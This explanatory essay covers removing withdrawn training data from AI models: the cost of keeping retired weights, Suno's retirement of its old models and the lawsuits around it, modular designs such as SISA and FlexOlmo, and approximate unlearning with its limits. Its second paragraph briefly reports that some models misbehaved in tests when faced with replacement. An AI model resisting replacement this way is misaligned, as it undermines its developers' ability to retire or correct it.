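Retiring an old model saves a developer the cost of serving it, but deleting the weights saves so little that there is hardly any financial reason to do it. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping it costs about $192 a year, a thousandth of the price of one idle server.

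Some developers also have reasons to keep the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included that some users value particular models, that old models are still useful for research, that models might have morally relevant preferences, and that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

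Anthropic's promise to preserve retired models conflicts with what a person who withdraws data might reasonably expect. If a retired Claude model had memorized her address, that address would stay in storage indefinitely. The practical danger is much smaller than with a public chatbot, because strangers can't query an archived model. But the developer can put an archived model back into service, and Anthropic kept offering Claude 3 Opus to paying subscribers after its official retirement. The GDPR also counts storage as processing, so if the weights are personal data, switching the model off does not end the developer's obligations. One person's erasure request probably would not override a voluntary promise to preserve a model, though a court order to destroy it would.

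### Suno's version 6

Suno, a music company whose service generates songs from written descriptions, went further than most developers by agreeing to replace and retire all its models at once. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued it for training on their recordings without permission. Warner settled in November 2025. According to the press release quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*, Suno agreed to launch licensed models in 2026, deprecate its current ones at that point, and restrict downloads.

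The old models stayed in service for another nine and a half months. On September 9, 2026, Suno released v6, a family of three models developed with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026) reports that Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company would retire the earlier models the same day. He also said Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data, with none from Universal or Sony.

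If Brody's account is right, v6 avoids the problem of the shared base model, and Suno's users had no overlap between old and new versions. But the case is unusual as a withdrawal because Warner, whose settlement led to the retirement, licensed its music for the new models. Suno left out recordings from Universal and Sony, which had not settled.

Suno could afford the change because a successor was due anyway and the business was large. Its previous major version came out in September 2025, according to Suno's *Introducing v5* (2025). Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that the company had more than two million paying subscribers and annual recurring revenue above $300 million by February 2026, and that investors valued it at $5.4 billion in June. Suno hasn't disclosed what v6 cost to train, but a hypothetical $10 million run would have equaled about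 twelve days of that revenue.

The licences also gave Suno replacement data, without which the new models might not have been good enough to sell. Its customers had less to lose than a bank or hospital does when a model disappears. Suno's *v6 FAQ* says customers keep their old songs, which are finished recordings that play without the model. Any new version of a song has to be made with v6, and Suno automatically moved customers' custom models to it. A developer that had published its weights, or whose customers had built regulated products on them, could not have replaced its old models as easily.

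How completely Suno separated v6 from its predecessors is less certain. Brody listed user data among the training material, and Suno told Music Business Worldwide that this meant preferences, not audio that users had uploaded. The service makes two versions of each song, and Suno records signals of which one the user prefers. A common way to learn from such choices is to train a scoring program r so that

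Pr(user prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and then to adjust the music model until its songs score well. If r gives two songs the same score, the predicted chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%.

To learn r this way, the program needs both songs as input, and the old models generated both. Suno may have learned r this way, or it may only have drawn general lessons, such as that listeners like clearer vocals. Preferences are a poor way to copy a particular recording, because one choice between two songs carries at most one bit of information, while three minutes of ordinary compressed audio contain about 23 million. Training v6 directly on songs that the old models generated would carry over far more information.

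Universal and Sony allege that Suno trained v6 on the outputs of its old models, partly through distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce an earlier one's behaviour. Their new suit, filed on September 18, covers more than 60,000 recordings and potentially $9 billion in damages, according to Schwarzkopp's *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (2026). The complaint calls v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". Suno rejects the claims, but Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reports that the company's reply lists users' creations as well as their preferences among the training data. On Suno, a user's creation is normally a song that one of its models generated, so this description is broader than the one the company gave at launch.

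Suno says it trained v6 from scratch, but outsiders can't verify this from what the company has published. When Engadget asked how the new models worked, Brody declined to give specifics (*Suno trained its v6 AI music models*). Constantin (2026) points out in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno has not said which catalogues it used or how much music they contained.

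Suno has not shown that it deleted the old weights either. Its FAQ and its launch announcement, *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), mention only retiring the models. The company still argues in court that the earlier training was fair use, according to Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026). It may not be free to delete the models yet, because American courts can punish a company that destroys relevant evidence during a lawsuit. Universal and Sony might also want Suno to keep them for now, since comparing them with v6 could help test whether v6 learned from the old models' output.

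## Training designs that keep data sources separate

Retraining is so expensive because a training run mixes all the data into the same weights. A developer that expects withdrawals can split the data before training so that each portion influences only one part of the model. When data is withdrawn, the developer can remove or retrain the affected part of the model and keep the rest. The developer can also keep withdrawable data out of the weights and have the model retrieve it at inference time.

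Before training starts, the developer has to choose a design that keeps data sources separate. *Unlearning in LLMs* calls designs that need special training pipelines impractical once a model is trained and deployed, so the owner of an existing model has to retrain it, add filters or edit its weights.

### SISA: one sub-model per shard

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known of these designs, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer randomly divides the records into non-overlapping shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, with no information passing between sub-models. Within each shard, the developer divides the records into slices, trains on the first slice, then continues on the first two, and so on, saving the weights after each step. To answer a question, the system runs every sub-model and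 takes a majority vote or averages their predictions.

When someone withdraws a record, the developer looks up its shard and slice, loads the weights it saved just before adding that slice, and retrains the shard's sub-model from there without the record. The other sub-models never processed the record, so they don't change. This is exact unlearning, because the same procedure could have produced the same system if the record had never been in the training data.

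With 20 equal shards, one deletion request requires retraining at most a twentieth of the system. Slicing saves less because the developer always has to repeat the last stages of a shard's training, which cover the most data. However many slices there are, the developer repeats at least two thirds of the shard's training on average, so slicing makes a single deletion at most 1.5 times as fast.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classifiers far smaller than today's language models, using 20 shards of 50 slices and withdrawing 0.003% of the records. On a set of shopping records, SISA handled eight requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On photographs of house numbers, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 requests only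 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs with the correct label among the classifier's five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points.

That loss is unsurprising, since each sub-model saw only about 64 photographs per category. The same measure fell by less than one point when the researchers started every sub-model from a model already trained on ImageNet and split only a second, smaller image collection into ten shards. However, withdrawing a photograph from ImageNet would still require full retraining, because only the second collection was sharded.

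### How scattered requests erase the saving

A given shard escapes one random request with probability 1 − 1/S, and it escapes K independent requests with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. If the developer handles K requests together, the share of shards it should expect to retrain is therefore

share = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

The table applies this to 20 shards and the earlier example of a $190 million training run. It leaves out slices and assumes that training all 20 sub-models costs as much as training one model. That holds if each sub-model has as many weights as the single model and is trained on a twentieth of the text.

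| Withdrawn together | Expected share of shards to retrain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random record | 5% | $9.5 million |
| 8 random records | 34% | $64 million |
| 20 random records | 64% | $122 million |
| 60 random records | 95% | $181 million |
| 100 random records | 99.4% | $189 million |
| 10,000 books from one publisher, all in one shard | 5% | $9.5 million |

The formula also explains most of the spread in the 2019 results. With 8, 18 and 39 requests, sharding alone should make retraining about 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast, and restarting from saved slices presumably produced most of the remaining speed-up. ImageNet's speed-up was poor mainly because it was the largest dataset, so the same percentage meant more requests. The difficulty of the task had little to do with it. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the advantage disappears once requests exceed about three times the number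 of shards.

Adding shards is a poor remedy. To keep the expected share of shards that need retraining below 10%, a developer needs nearly ten times as many shards as requests, or about 9,500 shards for 1,000 requests. Even on the simple tasks, accuracy fell by more than five points with more than 20 shards. SISA also uses more computation for every answer, because all the sub-models have to run.

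Sharding works better when data that people are likely to withdraw is kept in the same shard. A developer can do this easily for a publisher whose licence has an end date, but has to guess for individuals. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated users in three countries with different withdrawal rates and grouped their data by those rates. This reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that this grouping could also make a model less fair, since people whom a system treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw.

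To honor withdrawals, a developer that trains one undivided model and saves it at intervals has to return to the last version saved before the earliest withdrawn record was used and retrain from there. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, calculates that withdrawing K records at random positions in a single pass through the data means repeating about K/(K + 1) of the run, which is half for one record and 95% for 20. In one test, X replayed part of the training of a 2.8-billion-weight model without a random 5% of the records. The result matched a separate run of the same reduced procedure bit for bit, but the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

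### FlexOlmo: one expert module per source

SISA combines the sub-models' answers by an equal vote, which suits a classifier better than a chatbot. FlexOlmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), instead adds removable modules to a shared language model. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary language model, each layer has an attention block, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

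Many large models already use a mixture-of-experts structure, but their developers train all the experts and the router together on all the data, so removing an expert does not remove the influence of any particular data source. FlexOlmo trains its experts separately.

Ai2 first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then takes a copy of this model and adds a second expert to every layer, which starts as a duplicate of the public one. The owner freezes the original weights and trains only the new expert, on 50 billion tokens of its own data. Because every new expert learns to work with the same frozen public expert, the new experts also work reasonably well with one another when Ai2 combines them. In a trial with four sources, the combined model scored 46.7 on average, compared with 38.8 for a version without this coordinated training.

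The router needs a similar trick, because normally it learns by comparing all the experts on everyone's data. In FlexOlmo, each source i has its own vector r_i, a list of numbers that starts as the average embedding of sample documents from that source. An embedding is a numerical summary of what a text is about. The owner adjusts r_i while training its expert. When the finished model processes a token with internal representation x, it computes

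score_i = r_i · x + b_i

for each added expert and runs the four experts with the highest scores, giving more weight to those that score higher. The term b_i is a small negative handicap. Without it, experts that have competed only against the public model tend to claim too many tokens. To add a source, the developer inserts its expert and its vector. To withdraw the source, it deletes both, and no further training is needed.

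The full model combines the public expert with seven others, trained on news, creative writing, program code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. Ai2 could obtain all seven datasets itself, so they only simulate closed data. The model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token.

Shi and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks and report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model. Their average scores rise from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the full model, a gain of about 24%, so they presumably averaged in another way to get 41%. The public model was very weak in mathematics and programming, and much of the gain came from those two areas. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the programming score from 1.1 to 17.2. Across the other nine groups of tasks, the average rose from 50.8 to 56.7, or about 12%.

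Keeping the sources separate lowers scores, though modestly at this scale. In the four-source trial, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but needed twice as much compute. Limited to FlexOlmo's compute, and therefore to half the data, it scored 46.3.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from FlexOlmo, the model got worse at writing news and performed about the same on unrelated tasks. The possible loss was small, since the complete FlexOlmo scored 80.7 on news writing and the public model alone scored 76.0.

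Removal is exact in the basic design. No other weight in the model depends on the deleted source, so the remaining model is the one Ai2 would have assembled if the owner had never joined. An optional last step, meant to improve the router, weakens this guarantee. The developer trains a classifier on each owner's data to find similar public documents, then adjusts all the routing vectors together on those documents. After a withdrawal, the departed source still has a slight influence on the remaining vectors. To keep removal exact, the developer could repeat this step without that source. Skipping the step would also work, but the average score would be 51.3 instead of 52.4.

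### Smaller experts and later stages of training

FlexOlmo grows by more than 4 billion weights with each source, which is manageable for seven sources and hopeless for 700. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, shrink most of the experts to low-rank adapters. If W₀ is a table of weights in the public expert and W_i the corresponding table in an added expert, they store only an approximation of the difference:

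W_i ≈ W₀ + B_i A_i

Each source's adapter consists of two matrices, a tall B_i with r columns and a wide A_i with r rows, so a small r (the rank) means few numbers to store. At rank 16, the creative-writing expert shrinks from 4.33 billion weights to 23 million. The developer can still remove each source separately by deleting its adapter.

FlexMoRE with six added sources has 10.75 billion weights, compared with 33.27 billion for the same mixture with full-size experts, and it scored slightly higher across 120 tasks (47.18 against 45.46). In the best-scoring version, the mathematics adapter needed a rank of 2,048 and the news adapter a rank of 1. The tasks tested reasoning and general knowledge and left out FlexOlmo's news-writing test, so the scores are weak evidence of how much news the adapter retained. Pirchert and colleagues made the adapters by compressing finished experts, so a developer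 using this method has to delete both the original expert and the adapter when their source withdraws.

Separating data during pretraining is of limited use if post-training mixes it again. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) presents BAR, a method that gives each expert its own complete sequence of later training, including reinforcement learning where it helps. A 7-billion-weight model with added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety scored 49.1 on average. Repeating only the post-training on all the new data together gave 47.8, and also repeating the preceding stage of specialised pretraining gave 50.5.

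BAR also reduces the training needed for updates. A developer who adds four subjects one after another and retrains on everything each time processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 subjects' worth of data, compared with four under BAR. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the combined model's programming score by 16.5 points and its chat score by 1.9, and changed the other five scores by half a point or less.

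BAR is weaker than FlexOlmo for honoring withdrawals, however. Morrison and colleagues found that experts learn new behaviour badly if all the shared layers stay frozen. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with frozen layers and 46.4 after they unfroze the parts that handle new tokens. During reinforcement learning, they unfreeze all the shared layers for each expert, then average the resulting versions. Deleting the mathematics expert therefore leaves some influence of its data in the averaged layers. A developer that had kept each expert's version could average the remaining ones again and retrain the small router, which would probably make the removal exact with little computation. Morrison and colleagues tested adding and upgrading experts but did not test withdrawing them.

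*EMO* (2026), from another Ai2 project, describes a model that is less suited to withdrawal because its experts form around subject matter rather than ownership. During pretraining, all the tokens of one document must share a limited pool of experts, which leads the experts to specialise without anyone defining the subjects in advance. The model performs as well as an ordinary mixture of experts, and a user can run just the experts relevant to a task. But a publisher's articles on football may share experts with everyone else's, so no module can be removed to withdraw only that publisher's data.

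### Keeping the data out of the weights

A developer can also store withdrawable text in a searchable database. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves relevant passages and puts them into the prompt. Deleting a document from the database, along with any cached copies, stops the model from using it again. The same approach works for training examples. A company that would otherwise fine-tune a model on thousands of solved cases can include a few of them in each prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

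Choosing the best examples creates a small unlearning problem, because the choice may depend on the whole collection, including a record that someone later withdraws. *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called ERASE, which groups similar examples into clusters and picks the example nearest the centre of each. ERASE also rounds the centres to a coarse grid, so that deleting one example rarely moves them. In most cases the developer only has to check that the selection is unchanged.

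Deletion is then almost free, but every answer costs more because the model has to read the examples each time. Muresanu and colleagues combine the two costs in one measure. Let U be the cost of handling one deletion request and I the cost of answering one question. The number of questions per request at which a method M costs as much as ordinary fine-tuning is

C(M) = (U_M − U_fine-tuning) ÷ (I_fine-tuning − I_M)

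On a set of questions about sports, retraining the fine-tuned model took an average of 71 trillion operations per deletion request, while ERASE needed practically none. Answering a question took 7.0 billion operations with the fine-tuned model and 20.7 billion with ERASE using two examples in the prompt. The break-even point is therefore 71 trillion ÷ 13.7 billion, or about 5,200 questions. ERASE takes less computation overall if users ask fewer questions than that between deletion requests. With four examples, the break-even point falls to 2,600 questions, about the same as for SISA with four shards.

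These figures apply if the developer retrains separately for every request. If it instead waits for 100 requests and retrains once, the break-even point for two examples drops to about 52 questions per request.

A similar calculation for a frontier model uses invented usage figures. Suppose the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier cost example processes an extra 2,000 tokens of retrieved text with each question. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so the extra text takes 1.6×10^15 operations, or four seconds on one H100. At $2.74 an hour, that costs 0.3 cents. One full retraining costs $190 million, as much as the retrieved text for about 62 billion questions. A service answering a billion questions a day would spend that much on retrieved text in two months, or longer in practice, because many questions need no retrieved text. Still, a developer that could honor all withdrawals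 with one retraining a year might find retrieval more expensive.

Retrieval also can't replace everything that training does. It supplies facts and passages, but a model trained on little poetry won't write good poetry just because it retrieves two poems before each answer. On 15 difficult language tasks, Muresanu and colleagues found that putting a few examples in the prompt often worked as well as fine-tuning but sometimes worked much worse, and they knew of no way to predict which would happen. A database of novels also gives the model exact text to quote, so the developer may need broader permission from the author than for training alone.

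### What removing a module leaves behind

Suppose the novelist's publisher supplied her book to a model like FlexOlmo, and it was used to train the creative-writing expert. Deleting that expert would remove every other author's work as well. To remove only hers, the developer has to retrain the expert without her book, which is affordable at this scale. Ai2 trained the public model on 512 H100s for three days, or about 37,000 chip-hours. An expert is trained on a twentieth as much text, but the model is about 1.6 times as large during that training, so retraining would probably take 2,000 to 3,000 chip-hours and cost $5,000 to $8,000. A developer could pay that once a month to clear all the accumulated requests.

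The pirated copies are harder to remove because they are probably in the public web text. Ai2 used a classifier to filter news and creative writing out of that text, but no classifier catches every copy, and it would not remove a forum post that quotes three pages. Deleting or retraining the creative-writing expert does not remove the influence of this material on the public model. To do that, the developer has to retrain the public model and then every expert, since each expert was trained to work with the old public model. Morrison and colleagues report the same limitation in BAR, where upgrading the anchor model requires retraining every expert.

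Modular designs favour owners who supplied their data under an agreement, because their data has its own module, which can be removed if they withdraw. Pages that a crawler collected without asking their owners are in the public model, where withdrawal is most expensive.

A source may also be too small to train a module of its own. The novel has about 130,000 tokens, and a person's home page has even fewer, while a FlexOlmo expert trains on 50 billion. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) try to solve this with overlapping modules in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a billion-weight model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Each feed-forward block has 500 shared neurons (its smallest units), which are always active, and 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article's title determines a fixed, random-looking set of 100 sink neurons,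 each of which is active only for that article and any others whose sets include it.

During training, a fact found in only one article is stored mainly in that article's sinks, because few other articles change the neurons there. Facts that many articles repeat are stored in the shared neurons. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's sinks, the model lost most of the facts that only this article contained and kept those that other articles also supported. It behaved much like a model retrained without the article. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, the model relearned the text from excerpts no faster than a model never trained on the books learned it, whereas a conventional edit was reversed within ten training steps. The method did not reduce general ability, and the model averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard model.

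This is approximate unlearning, since the shared neurons also learn from every article. In the experiments, the system stopped activating an article's sink neurons but kept their weights, so someone with access to the weights could turn the neurons back on. The developer could permanently set those weights to zero, but each sink neuron serves one article in 80, or about 75,000 articles. The shard formula applies again, with S = 80. After 80 permanent deletions, 63% of the sink neurons would be gone, along with much of what the model had learned about the remaining articles. Ghosal and colleagues also leave open what happens in larger models, after post-training, and when a request doesn't match a source defined in advance, such as a request to remove a phone number that appears in 30 articles.

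Removing a module does not affect text the model has already generated or copies of the module held elsewhere. If a developer used FlexOlmo with its news expert to write practice questions for training a successor, deleting the expert later would not change the successor. Copies of the expert can also spread. Pirchert and colleagues built FlexMoRE without Ai2's involvement, using the experts that Ai2 had published. They could not use the educational-text expert because Ai2 had not made it public. If the owner of the news data had then withdrawn it, Ai2 could have deleted its own news expert, but the Danish adapter derived from that expert would still exist.

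An owner that shares an expert also shares whatever the expert has memorized. Shi and colleagues prompted models with the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and tried to extract nearly exact continuations. They succeeded for 1.6% of the documents with a model trained only on mathematics after the public stage, and for 0.7% with the combined FlexOlmo. The rate was 0.1% for a public model not trained on the set, apparently because some openings have only one natural continuation. These rates are low, but the researchers recommend training with differential privacy if the data is sensitive.

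### Who uses these designs

The clearest adopter of FlexOlmo is Danish Foundation Models, which develops open language models for Danish. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the project chose FlexOlmo as its starting point because Danish hospitals, universities and public bodies hold useful text that they can't share. Project members developed FlexMoRE so that such institutions could run the combined model on modest hardware. The article names no hospital or agency that has contributed an expert, and the published FlexMoRE experiments used Ai2's data sources, so training with Danish institutions' data is still mostly a plan. The plan's main attraction is that owners can keep their data on their own systems, with the ability to withdraw it later as an additional benefit.

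Frontier developers have less reason to adopt modular designs. Most of their text comes from web crawls, which mix pages from millions of owners without labelling who owns each page. They have enough computing to train on all their data at once, and in the FlexOlmo trial, a model trained that way with twice the computing scored 3.7 points higher than the modular one. Modular models can also take more computing to run. A FlexOlmo version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much per token as the ordinary 7-billion-weight model it outperformed. Finally, a frontier developer can wait and leave withdrawn data out of its next base model.

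Developers may also have a commercial reason to avoid removable modules. Anyone who can run the model with and without a source's module can roughly measure what that source is worth. A publisher would want that estimate when its licence comes up for renewal, and the developer might prefer that the publisher not have it.

Separation makes the most sense for a few large sources that the developer can identify in advance and expects to lose on a known date, such as a newspaper archive licensed for three years. The developer can keep the archive out of the base model's training data and train a separate expert on it, provided the archive improves the product enough to justify the extra weights. The licence could then require the developer to delete the expert on the day the licence expires.

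## Editing a trained model instead of retraining it

When all of a model's training data is mixed in the same weights, the developer has no module to remove but can still edit the weights. Approximate unlearning does this, usually with a short extra round of training. It costs so little that it would solve most of the problem if it worked reliably.

### Four ways to edit the weights

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. It moves the weights in the direction that raises the model's error ℓ on the forget set F:

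w_new = w + η∇ℓ(F; w)

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so it has no upper limit. It rises from 0.7 to 4.6 as that probability falls from 50% to 1%, and to 13.8 at one in a million. Nothing in the formula stops the process once the model no longer recites the novel, and if it runs for too long the model can't write anything sensible. Most versions therefore add the retained data R and minimize

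−ℓ(F; w) + λℓ(R; w)

where λ sets how much the retained data counts. Some versions replace the second term with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on R.

Preference-style methods borrow from the training that teaches chatbots which of two answers people like better. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the withdrawn text as a rejected answer with no preferred alternative. As Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, explain, it amounts to gradient ascent with an adjustable weight on each update. If p is the probability that the edited model gives to the text and p₀ the probability that the original gave, the weight is

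2p^β ÷ (p^β + p₀^β)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. With β = 1, the weight starts at 1, drops to 0.18 when the text has become a tenth as likely, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. The updates fade out by themselves, which makes NPO gentler than plain gradient ascent.

A third approach changes the model's internal activity. Representation misdirection (RMU) picks one layer and minimizes

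‖h(F) − c·u‖² + α‖h(R) − h₀(R)‖²

Here h is the layer's activity in the edited model, h₀ is its activity in the original, u is a random direction, and c and α are settings. The first term pushes the activity toward noise on withdrawn text, and the second keeps it unchanged on all other text.

Influence-based updates try to calculate where retraining would have ended up:

w_new = w + H⁻¹∇ℓ(F; w)

H describes how the error on the retained data curves around the current weights. Suppose the "model" is only the average of ten numbers, which is 5, and someone withdraws the number 14. With half the squared distance as the error, the slope for the withdrawn number is 5 − 14 = −9 and the curvature from the other nine is 9. The formula gives 5 − 9 ÷ 9 = 4, exactly the average of the remaining numbers. (Researchers use the same calculation to estimate how much a record contributed to a model.)

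It works perfectly here because the error curve is a parabola. For a model with 8 billion weights, the curve is far more complicated, and H would have 64 quintillion entries. Xie and colleagues avoid storing H and prove that, for squared error, no method can do substantially better than theirs. But the proof requires far more withdrawn records than parameters, which isn't the case when one novel is withdrawn from a language model with billions of weights.

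### The price of an edit

Suppose a developer edits the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier cost example by running it through the novel's 130,000 tokens ten times, along with an equal amount of retained text, for a total of 2.6 million tokens. This takes 6.2×10^18 operations by the usual formula, about one sixteen-millionth of the original training. That is 4.3 chip-hours, or $12. Methods that also run the original model need about a third more computation.

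The developer will have to try many settings and test the results, but even a hundred attempts would cost only about $1,200 in chip time. The expensive parts are finding the text to remove and confirming that the edit worked.

### What a certificate would guarantee

Certified unlearning comes with a proof that the edited model is close to a retrained one, in the sense of the ε and δ defined earlier. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Forget?*, use a slightly stronger version. For any two forget sets F and F′ that the developer might have had to remove, and every set S of possible outcomes, an unlearning procedure U must satisfy

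Pr[U(R, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(R, F′) ∈ S] + δ

Someone who inspects the edited model can then hardly tell which data it used to contain.

A developer can meet this requirement by adding random noise to the weights and then training briefly on the retained data to repair the damage. The noise has to be large enough to hide the difference between the old model and the retrained one. Van Waerebeke and colleagues set its standard deviation to

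κ · r · L/μ, with κ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ÷ ε

where r is the withdrawn share of the data, L limits how strongly one record can pull on the weights, and μ is the minimum curvature of the error. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, κ is about 4.8.

The calculation depends on the error being strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Removing a small share of the data can shift that point only a short way. A large language model's error has many valleys, and two runs on identical data can end in different ones, so nobody can put a useful limit on the distance to the retrained model. The proof also assumes that training reached the lowest point, but developers of language models stop well before that. Van Waerebeke and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are "not directly applicable to most neural networks". Training the whole model with differential privacy from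 the start would give a guarantee without any later edit, but it would considerably reduce the model's quality.

### When unlearning beats retraining

Even for bowl-shaped problems, unlearning is not always cheaper. Van Waerebeke and colleagues compared the number of training steps that the best unlearning method needs with the number needed to retrain. If the developer tolerates some extra error and the privacy demand is modest, adding noise is enough and no training is necessary. If the developer wants almost no extra error or near-perfect removal, no method of the kind they studied can avoid a fixed share of the retraining effort. Between these extremes, the ratio is at most about

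(r ÷ (1 − r))² × (1 + dκ²) × e₀/e

where d is the number of parameters, e the extra error that the developer accepts and e₀ the error before any training.

Because r is squared, small withdrawals take very little computation. With n records, a common target for e/e₀ is 1/n. At κ ≈ 1, removing one record then takes roughly d/n of the computation needed to retrain, or 0.1% for a model with 1,000 parameters and a million records. The advantage over retraining disappears when about √(n/d) records are removed, which is 32 in this example. Experiments with simple models on artificial data and on small images of handwritten digits showed the same three regimes.

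For a frontier model with 400 billion weights, trained on 42 trillion tokens (about 42 billion pages of 1,000 tokens each), d/n is nearly 10. The formula therefore guarantees no saving, even when only one page is withdrawn. This is only suggestive, since the theory doesn't cover such models. The theory also covers only methods that don't use the withdrawn data, whereas gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all train on it.

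Unusual data is harder to remove. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) shows that with standard certified techniques, removing a single record very unlike the rest of the training data can take longer than retraining. A novel in an invented dialect might be such a record.

### Content that comes back

Without a usable proof, researchers have to rely on tests. Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped the field. TOFU consists of questions and answers about invented authors, and MUSE uses real news articles and books. In both, researchers fine-tune a model on all the material, make it unlearn part, and compare it with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. The comparison takes relatively little compute because it repeats only the fine-tuning. But it may make unlearning methods look more effective than they are, because material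 learned in a brief final stage could be easier to remove than a book that appeared several times in the pretraining data.

Many methods that did well on these benchmarks did worse once the models were compressed. Companies often compress models to save memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place, and 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight.

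A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If two neighbouring values are 0.10 and 0.20, an edit that moves a weight from 0.17 to 0.16 disappears, because both round to 0.20. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives this explanation and finds that the finer 8-bit compression mostly preserves the edits. The 400-billion-weight model in the earlier examples uses 8 bits, so its edit might survive. But compressing it to 4 bits would halve the memory it needs, and anyone who downloads an open model can do this.

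Newer unlearning methods hold up better under compression. After unlearning with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression raised the score for verbatim memorization of MUSE's news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8, but it raised the score for knowledge of their content from 19.4 to 28.8. Neither score rose for the books. The problem is not solved in general, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the observation that compression harms forgetting more than usefulness.

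Later training can also undo an edit. In one study that Bogen and colleagues cite, a model recovered suppressed knowledge after further training on unrelated, harmless text. This matters commercially because customers routinely fine-tune models and could reverse an edit without meaning to. A developer should therefore make the edit as late as possible and test the model again in the form that customers receive. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applies a similar check to measures of forgetting, comparing 20 of them on 150 edited models before and after compression and renewed training.

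Traces of withdrawn data can also show up when a model is tested on inputs close to the withdrawn ones. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) made imperceptibly small changes to withdrawn photographs. For more than 7% of the photographs, the edited model still recognised altered versions that a retrained model tended to get wrong. These were small image classifiers, so the percentage is weak evidence about language models, but Hsu and colleagues also prove that an ε-δ certificate doesn't rule the problem out.

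A sturdier method is to train another model on the edited model's answers. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a version that partly scrambles the edited model's weights, then repairs the result by training it to imitate the edited model. More scrambling made the removal withstand later training better, but the repair took more computation. In the language experiments, this tradeoff between robustness and computation was roughly linear. The researchers let the repair run for up to one full pass through the pretraining data, so at its most thorough the method approaches the amount of computation needed for the retraining it was supposed to avoid.

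### Choosing the text to remove

Most benchmarks supply the forget set, the data that the unlearning method must remove. In practice, people ask for a song or a book to be removed, and someone has to find its text in the training data. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found passages from the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training corpus. Its lyrics also appeared elsewhere, in a code file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review.

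They then tested the whole process on six models with 7 to 32 billion weights. For each model, they chose 50 songs and books that it could partly reproduce, searched training corpora for matching text, and edited the model with a simplified form of NPO. The number of passages they could extract fell by about 21% for the 50 works and by 23% to 26% for works that nobody had asked to remove.

Using the works' own text as the forget set was far more effective, reducing extractable passages by 99%. But it also reduced extractable passages from the other works by 86%, and the models lost an average of 5.5 points on six tests of general ability. One model lost 38 points on a reasoning test. Another method, UNDIAL, trains a model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the score of the true next token. It removed all the works' extractable passages from the three models tested and left their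 average ability intact, but it also suppressed 84% of the passages from other works.

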